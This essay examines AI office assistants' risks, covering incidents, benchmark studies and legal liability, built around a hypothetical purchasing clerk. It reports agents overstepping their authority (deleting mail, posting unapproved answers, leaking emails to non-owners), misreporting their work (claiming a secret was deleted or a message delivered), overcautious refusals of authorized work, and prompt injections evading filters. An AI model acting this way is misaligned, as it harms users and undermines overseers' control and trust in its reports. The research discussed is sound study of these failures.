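The likely cause is context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task fills that space, the software replaces older material with a shorter version. Yue's real inbox was much larger than the test one, and her instruction was probably lost when the software shortened the older text. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had removed the standing instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but thought she might have missed one.

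Her limit existed only as a sentence in the text the model was reading, while the agent's permission to delete email was set on the mail server, where compaction couldn't affect it. When the sentence disappeared, the agent could still delete email but no longer had the instruction to get her consent first. With read-only access, it couldn't have deleted any email even if it had lost all her instructions. Weeks of good behaviour in a small inbox couldn't have revealed the problem, so a firm that tests an assistant on a quiet mailbox should be cautious about the result.

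In another incident at Meta, in March, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had asked on an internal forum. The Information, which saw the incident report, writes that the agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was meant only for the engineer, according to the account quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, and its advice was wrong.

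Another employee followed the advice. For nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could reach systems holding sensitive company and user data, as The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had misused user data.

A person, not the agent, opened those systems, and bad advice from a human colleague could have had the same result. But the engineer had asked for an analysis, which a drafting tool could also produce, and would normally have been able to read it and catch the mistake before anyone else saw it. Because the agent had access to the forum, it could publish the analysis there without that review.

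None of these agents was Copilot Cowork, and two of the three users worked at a company that builds AI. The cases also became public because their results were conspicuous. An agent that copies the wrong colleague on a routine email doesn't get into the news, and possibly nobody in the office notices.

### Agents with their own email accounts

An assistant also has to decide whose requests to carry out. Colleagues will send requests to the clerk's assistant or to a mailbox it manages. Most of them are entitled to some of what the assistant can access, but few to all of it.

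In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, a chat server, file storage and nearly unrestricted control of a virtual computer. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them fail, so the study falls somewhere between ordinary use and attack. But the researchers often did nothing more technical than ask, and some of their requests could have come from a pushy colleague.

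The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and asked an agent for a list of recent emails. The agent sent a file with the senders and subjects of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text, the agent sent it for nine unrelated emails.

Another agent managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted an invented owner's private details. The agent refused when someone asked for the Social Security number contained in one of the emails. But when the same person asked for the whole email, it sent the message with the number, a bank account number and medical details included. The agent apparently treated the number as secret but not the email that contained it. The purchasing clerk's assistant could make the same mistake if it withheld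 a rival's price from a reply and then forwarded the thread where the price appears.

In a third case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that held it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after the researcher pressed it and confirmed twice, it reset its own mail setup. This cut it off from its mailbox, and its owner had to reinstall everything. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

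Shapira and colleagues also saw agents decline requests, and found that they generally waited for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. The study shows that an agent can have access to a mailbox without understanding who may receive its contents. It wasn't designed to estimate failure rates, and its agents had far more freedom than an employer would normally allow.

### Tests with ordinary requests

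*Task Success Is Not Enough* measured how often assistants exceed their authority. It gave 11 models the same 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, with no hostile text and no harmful requests. Each task contained a trap of a kind that arises in ordinary office work. A program compared every change the agent made with the changes the request allowed, so no one had to judge whether the agent had been reasonable.

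The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. In about half of those runs, someone outside the organisation could see the result.

| Trap | Example request | Unauthorised change | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's email about the plan | Forwards one of two matching emails without asking which | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer about an outage | Also comments on a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
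| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request | Replies to an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% |
| Knock-on effects | Move a review to eleven | Sends new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

The ambiguity figure counts any change an agent made before asking a question, including a correct guess, so it isn't the share of emails that went to the wrong place. Still, the agents had been explicitly told to ask when a request was ambiguous, and often didn't. They mostly asked when the item stood alone, but when it belonged to an email thread, a recurring meeting or a set of linked tickets, they acted without asking 76.1% of the time. Only eight tasks combined an ambiguous request with a linked item, so the exact figure is uncertain, but nearly everything in a purchasing mailbox belongs to a thread.

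The other traps raise the question of where an assistant's authority ends. A good human assistant often does a little more than the request, and many people who move a meeting would want the outside partners to know. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reasonably treats its boundaries as a default that others can inspect and change. But people in a real office would thank an assistant for some of the actions it counts as violations, though not for others, such as cancelling a whole series instead of one meeting.

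Models that were about equally good at finishing the work differed greatly in how often they overstepped. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 13.4%. A demonstration in which the assistant finishes every task won't reveal these differences. Developers have released newer models since, so for an employer choosing a product, these figures are mainly a reason to ask the vendor for equivalent figures for current models.

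The test records which item the agent changed, which fields it changed, and whether the change reached an outsider. It therefore catches an assistant that acts on the wrong item, but not one that oversteps while acting on the right one. If the clerk's assistant replied to the right supplier but quoted a rival's price or accepted a split delivery, the test would probably count the reply as authorised.

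*ClawsBench* (2026), another test in a simulated workplace, gives examples of such mistakes. In a task with a confidential email, agents removed the budget figures but still sent the message to outside recipients. Elsewhere, an agent shared a whole folder of client contracts with two people and reported that this gave them the access they needed. In a task about tidying an inbox, Claude Opus 4.6 set up at least 23 filters that would send future mail from legitimate companies to the trash. Some agents couldn't find the chat channel for the person they were supposed to message, posted the message in a different one, and reported that they had delivered it.

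GPT-5.4 also made the opposite error, refusing 39 runs because a command-line tool displayed a warning that authentication was disabled. A firm can't fix overreach simply by making the assistant more cautious, because it will then refuse work it is authorized to do.

### Why agents overstep

More reasoning doesn't seem to keep agents within their authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) based 286 tasks on real incidents and gave each a written statement of what the agent was allowed to do. It tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, in three programs for running agents. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the tasks, and the higher effort didn't consistently change that.

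The agents overstepped about as often when the action did direct harm as when it didn't, so a safety test that checks only for harm would miss many actions the user hadn't allowed. Harmless pressures in the situation also led to more overstepping than malicious instructions did. That result depends on which pressures and attacks the researchers wrote, so it doesn't prove that accidents outnumber attacks in offices. Still, a firm that spends its whole budget on detecting hostile email could be missing the larger part of the problem.

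One explanation is that extra access helps assistants reach the user's goal. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that widen their own authority step by step for this reason. Each of its 648 test cases has a permitted route that works but takes effort, as well as an unauthorised shortcut, so the agent never needs extra authority to finish the task. In purchasing, the permitted route might be to ask the warehouse how many hinges are left and wait for an answer. The shortcut might be to find the latest count in a colleague's mailbox, which the clerk's account can still open from when she covered for him. A permission check can't distinguish the two routes because her account has access to both.

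*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* found that asking the user before finishing a task helped agents stay within their authority. That supports having users approve actions, though a request to approve "reply to hinge supplier" wouldn't show whose mailbox the number in the reply came from.

### From a test to an ordinary week

These rates don't measure the chance that an assistant will overstep on a given task at work. Researchers put a trap in every task of the office test, but many supplier emails contain no trap. The agents in that test also acted without anyone's approval, while Cowork normally requires approval before it sends a message.

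The missing number is how often ordinary work contains a trap. Suppose the clerk's assistant handles 20 supplier emails a day for 250 days, or 5,000 a year, and makes an unauthorised change in 15.2% of those with a trap. If one email in a hundred has one:

5,000 × 0.01 × 0.152 ≈ 8 unauthorised changes a year, before any approval

If one in ten has one, the answer is 76. The first figure might be tolerable, but the second probably isn't, and the firm can't tell from the published cases or the tests which is closer to the truth.

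To measure how often assistants exceed their authority, someone would have to take a random sample of finished tasks and compare everything the assistant changed with what the clerk had asked for. Counting complaints wouldn't be enough. The comparison would have to cover settings as well as messages and files, because a mail filter the assistant set up in March could still be deleting a supplier's delivery warnings in June.

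## Can anyone show afterwards who acted, and who answers for it?

When an assistant does something its user never asked for, somebody has to work out what happened. Suppose the hinge supplier emails the purchasing clerk to ask whether it should repeat order 2217. At 12:41, while she is at lunch, a reply goes out from her account saying, "Yes, please go ahead." Two weeks later, 4,000 hinges arrive with an invoice for $8,000, though the workshop needed only 1,000. The clerk says she never saw the reply, but the supplier has an order confirmation with her name on it.

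The authorship and responsibility assumptions would make this her order and her fault. To find out whether either holds here, the firm needs four facts:

- whose account sent the reply
- whether a person or the assistant sent it
- whose instruction the assistant was following
- what the assistant had read before it wrote

The place to look for them is the audit log, the system's record of which account did what, and when.

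### What Microsoft records about Cowork

On its product page, Microsoft promises that "Cowork actions are auditable". The account is easy to identify, because Microsoft includes the user and the time in every audit entry for Copilot. But Microsoft's developer page *Send Outlook messages from another user* explains that an administrator can let a program send email as anyone in the organisation. The reply could therefore have come from software the clerk has never used, such as an old invoicing program. A small firm can check this quickly, since few programs should have that permission.

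It is harder to tell whether the clerk or the assistant sent the reply. Microsoft lists typical audit events for Cowork, including a user starting a conversation, running a scheduled prompt or starting a browser task, and Cowork creating a file in OneDrive. Sending an email isn't on the list, but the list isn't complete, so Cowork's emails may well leave their own entries. A firm can find out by having Cowork send one test email, sending another by hand, and comparing the two in the log.

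Browser tasks raise a similar problem outside the firm. Cowork carries them out using the user's existing sign-ins, and Microsoft records each task Cowork starts. If the assistant placed the order on the supplier's website, the firm would have a record that a task began, but the supplier's records would presumably show an ordinary visit by the clerk.

The fields Microsoft describes for a Copilot audit entry identify each message in a conversation and mark it as a prompt or a response, but they don't include the text. To read the instruction, an investigator has to look in the user's mailbox, where the firm can retrieve it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tools for finding evidence in legal cases. According to Microsoft, that includes full Cowork conversations, the wording of scheduled prompts and the conversation from each scheduled run. Microsoft doesn't mention event-driven tasks separately,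 though their runs are probably stored as conversations too.

None of the common audit fields shows whether the user approved an action, though the transcript might. If it doesn't, the firm can't distinguish a reply that the clerk approved from one that her trigger sent without her approval.

The record of what the assistant read is surprisingly good. A Copilot audit entry can list every file and email that Copilot opened for a request, along with any confidentiality label and a flag if Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in it. For the repeat order, the list might contain the supplier's email, the old order and the order sheet, but not the stock list, which would explain much of the mistake. The list doesn't show which item led to the word "yes". The absence of an injection flag is also only weak evidence that there was no attack, since attacks such as EchoLeak got past Microsoft's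 filter.

These records cover Microsoft's own assistants. Microsoft logs other companies' AI applications only after a firm turns on pay-as-you-go billing, and Microsoft keeps those entries for 180 days. If the clerk used Claude Cowork through a connector and nobody had turned on the billing, the firm might have to depend on Anthropic's records.

### Tracing a single email

In a May 2026 test described in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber had a custom agent send an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address. The agent had its own identity and acted for a signed-in user, so Microsoft had more to record than it would for an assistant that acts only through its user's account.

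The mail log recorded the user, agent, recipient, subject and time. But it listed the agent only as a long string of characters, and the network address in the entry belonged to Microsoft. Graeber used identifiers in that entry to find the matching request in a second log, which contained the true network address. A third log, of sign-ins, contained the agent's name and the permissions it had used.

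Even then, no field recorded that the agent had acted on the user's behalf. Graeber inferred it from a combination of two values, after reproducing every type of sign-in to learn what each looks like. A security specialist can do this, but the cabinet maker's part-time IT person probably can't, at least not in an afternoon.

The three entries also left out the agent's instruction and what it had read. The mail entry shows that the agent didn't save a copy to the Sent Items folder, where a clerk would look first if she doubted she had written an email.

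### What Google records

In Google's Workspace Studio, the nearest equivalent to an event-driven task is a "flow". Until August 2026, flows could draft an email but not send one. When a flow sends an email or edits a file, the log entry now includes an identifier for the flow and its owner's name, according to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026).

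Google's *Workspace Studio log events* lists fields that record several of the facts an investigator needs. The log still names the owner as the "actor", but a true-or-false field, "By an agent", shows whether an agent took the action. "User approved" is true if somebody approved the action and blank otherwise. Another field shows whether an event triggered the run or the owner was testing the flow.

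Google's records have gaps as well. The new context applies only to flows created since the update, so older flows still leave vaguer entries. Google's *Gmail log events* notes that entries for message delivery don't include the agent. When an employee uses Google's Gemini assistant directly, *Gemini for Workspace log events* puts actions "initiated or assisted by Gemini" in one category, with the employee as the actor, though an investigator would want to know whether Gemini initiated the action or only assisted with it.

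Google has kept records of reading for longer. In 2024, it began logging each Drive file that Gemini opens for a user (Google, 2024), and it added Gmail messages the following year (Google, *Updates to Gmail log events*, 2025).

| What the investigator needs | Copilot Cowork | A new Google flow |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account | Yes | Yes |
| Person or assistant | Yes for some actions; Microsoft's list of typical events doesn't include sending email | Yes for most actions, but not in mail delivery entries |
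| Whose instruction | In the conversation text, through a separate search | The flow, its owner and how the run started |
| Whether the user approved | Not among the common audit fields | Yes |
| What the assistant read | A list of files and emails | Entries for files and emails that Gemini opens |

When the log doesn't show who acted, investigators rely on circumstantial evidence. Google's *Stop a Workspace Studio flow as an admin* suggests looking for activity that repeats on a regular schedule at all hours, since few employees work that way. This doesn't help identify who sent a single reply at 12:41 on a weekday.

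### When the log was wrong

An entry can also be missing when the documentation says there should be one. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that it had opened the file. He found that if a user asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer, the log entry didn't mention the file, as described in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

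An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential documents unnoticed. It could also happen by accident, as it did when Korman was trying to produce log entries for a product test. Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem to Microsoft about a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and completed a fix on 17 August 2025, and Korman made the flaw public shortly afterwards. Customers didn't have to install anything, and according to Pistachio, Microsoft had no plans to tell them about the flaw. That decision is hard to defend, because a customer who doesn't know about a gap may treat a missing entry as proof that nobody opened the file. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix with a request of the same kind, and it worked. But the fix presumably couldn't restore entries that were never made,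 so logs from before it may still be incomplete.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a later gap, in August and September 2025, when Microsoft didn't log four types of change to custom agents, such as removing the sign-in requirement or sharing the agent with more people. Microsoft logged all four after a fix in October, but in later tests two of them appeared in the logs only occasionally or not at all. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. If a colleague had changed the clerk's agent during such a gap, the firm might have blamed the clerk for the colleague's settings.

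Complete records can also create legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that files an assistant opened even briefly could become relevant in a lawsuit. If the cabinet maker and the hinge supplier ended up in court, the supplier's lawyers could ask for everything the assistant had consulted, which might include the rival's confidential quotation.

### What the supplier sees

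The supplier has no access to the firm's logs. It has the email, and two fields in an email determine who seems to have sent it. "From" is the person the message comes from, and "sender" is whoever actually sent it. In Microsoft's mail system, two permissions let one account send for another:

- With Send As, both fields hold the same name, and the recipient can't tell that anyone else was involved.
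- With Send on Behalf, the fields differ, and the recipient sees something like "Purchasing Assistant on behalf of" the clerk.

Cowork uses the clerk's own permissions, so neither arrangement should apply. Both fields would hold her name, and the supplier would receive an ordinary email from her. The on-behalf-of flow for sign-ins has a similar name, but the label in the email depends on the mailbox permissions.

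Google's default is more open. According to *Manage flow attribution visibility (beta)*, recipients inside and outside the organisation see the flow's name, its owner's name and a badge, unless an administrator turns this off. If the owner reviewed the action first, Google may show the owner as the author instead. That seems right, since someone who has read and approved a message has adopted it as their own. But some Google apps don't support the label and always show the owner.

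An agent with its own account would avoid the confusion. With Cowork, the clerk could tell the assistant to end every email with a line about who wrote it, though the model might leave that line out.

### Does the confirmation bind the firm?

The invoice raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the firm owes the supplier the price, whether it is liable for harm its assistant causes, and whether it may discipline the clerk.

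If both companies are American and the clerk approved the reply, this is an ordinary contract made by email. If her trigger sent the reply without her reading it, the main law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The section also covers contracts between a program and a person, such as the supplier's salesperson.

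The firm therefore can't escape the order just by showing that nobody read the reply. Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it. The drafters had programs with preset rules in mind, but they foresaw software that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

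Even under Section 14, ordinary contract law decides whether the supplier made an offer, whether the reply accepted it, and on what terms, so an automated message isn't always binding. Here the firm would probably lose, because the supplier offered to repeat a known order and received a clear yes from the account of someone who regularly places such orders.

The firm's best argument would be that the order was a mistake. Section 10 of the Act covers errors, but it protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it. It could help the salesperson, but not the firm whose own assistant got the order wrong. Under general contract law, a party that alone made a mistake can sometimes cancel if the other side had reason to know about it. An order for 400,000 hinges ought to make the supplier suspicious, but one for 4,000,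 the same as last time, wouldn't.

The United Nations trade law commission's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting proposes a rule for such cases. A party could not rely on an automated action if it knew, or should have known, that the other side couldn't reasonably have expected that action. The rule is only a model for countries to adopt, and it would do little for the cabinet maker, because a supplier who thinks the clerk wrote the email has no reason to suspect that the order surprised her.

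The split delivery might be easier to undo. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the American rules on selling goods, a supplier normally has to deliver an order all at once unless the parties agree otherwise. A buyer who has waived a requirement like this can usually insist on it again by giving reasonable notice, unless the supplier has already changed its plans so much that going back would be unjust. If the clerk notices the sentence after lunch and calls, she has a good chance of restoring the single delivery, but by Friday the truck may have left.

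### Is the firm liable for harm?

Besides keeping the promises in its contracts, the firm may have to pay for harm its assistant causes, even to someone who never dealt with the assistant. If the assistant emails the rival's confidential price to the hinge supplier, the rival could sue for breach of confidence or breach of a non-disclosure agreement.

The best-known decision on an organisation's AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website said the airline didn't accept such claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible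 for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission".

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer reasonable care, the information was wrong, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another. The damages were C$650.88.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, the argument that failed for Air Canada would be weaker for the cabinet maker. Moffatt knew, or could have guessed, that he was dealing with a chatbot, whereas the supplier got an email in the name of someone it had known for years.

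California has since barred a version of this argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the law covers both vendors and their customers. Defendants can still argue about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and who else was at fault. In a Californian court, the cabinet maker could argue that a hidden instruction in a stranger's email caused the harm, but it would need the record of what the assistant had read to support that.

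Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, also says that people remain accountable for agents. It advises organisations to divide responsibilities clearly, decide which actions need human approval, and check whether that approval works in practice. It spreads the duties across managers, technical teams and users instead of leaving them all with whoever typed the request.

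In most of these cases, the claim would be against the firm. An employee who places an order for her employer normally doesn't become a party to the contract. Employers also generally have to pay for harm their staff negligently cause at work. In principle, a person harmed could sue the employee as well, but the employee is unlikely to have the money to pay.

### May the firm discipline the clerk?

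The firm may owe the supplier $8,000 and still have no good reason to discipline anyone. In the United States, the law often won't protect the employee, because most private employers can dismiss a worker for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory or otherwise forbidden. Where a union contract requires just cause, arbitrators commonly ask whether the employee knew the rule and whether the employer investigated fairly and treats others the same way. In Britain, an employer that dismisses someone for misconduct must genuinely believe it occurred, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation.

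Under either standard, the firm would need the four facts and a rule that she broke. The old rule about checking output probably doesn't cover a reply she never used, but Convictional's rule on approving each action clearly would. The firm would then have to show that she loosened the trigger, and Microsoft's list of typical audit events doesn't include changes to how much a trigger may do alone. If the log doesn't record that change, a screenshot of the setting would show what the trigger may do now, but not who changed it or when.

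Suppose she did approve the reply, on her phone while eating. That looks like her fault, though less so if the firm gives her forty approval requests a day. A fair employer would ask what a careful colleague with the same workload would have caught.

### Should whoever delegates have to answer?

One view is that the clerk must answer because she delegated. She chose to let a trigger write to suppliers and enjoyed the time it saved. The supplier had no say in that choice and no way to protect itself, so it shouldn't bear the loss. If the clerk could keep the benefit and disown the mistakes, careful people would suffer for careless ones. Microsoft relies on a similar idea when it states that Cowork "doesn't take autonomous action without user direction or approval". On this view, a standing instruction is a direction, so the clerk asked for whatever follows from it.

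That argument is convincing about the supplier, but it is a stronger case for holding the firm responsible than for holding the clerk responsible. The firm bought the product, enabled it and decided which folders she could open. It also gets most of the benefit, because she spends the time saved on other work for the same salary. The law makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes for roughly these reasons. And if her manager told her to use the assistant to get through twice as many orders, it is hard to say that she chose to delegate.

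The other side holds that people can't answer for actions they could neither predict nor see. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and operators can't predict or control them well enough for blame to be fair. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, has described how blame in such cases tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who barely controlled the system. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A clerk who uses an office assistant is at particular risk of this, because her name is on every email it sends.

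The usual reply is that she can be responsible without having foreseen this particular email. A driver who falls asleep can't steer, but we blame him because he could have stopped when he felt tired. Similarly, the clerk knew when she loosened the trigger that emails would go out unread and that some would probably be wrong. She is responsible for that choice, and the order for 4,000 hinges is the kind of mistake it risked.

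This reply is strong for the hinges but weak for some of the other cases. EchoLeak only required staff to ask Copilot an ordinary question, so even a careful user would have had no reason to stop earlier. Selecting "Don't ask again" falls in between, because the clerk can't be sure which later emails it covers. To blame her for an earlier choice, the firm has to show that she could have known what she was choosing.

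It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for the choices it could make knowingly. The clerk answers for her standing instruction, for how broad she made the trigger, and for what she approved after a real chance to read it. The firm answers for the product, for the access it gave the assistant, and for keeping records good enough to tell these cases apart. So she should explain why she let the trigger send replies unread, help arrange the return of 3,000 hinges, and turn approvals back on. If the firm can't establish whether she or the assistant wrote "Yes, please go ahead", it probably still owes the supplier $8,000, but it shouldn't put a warning in her file.
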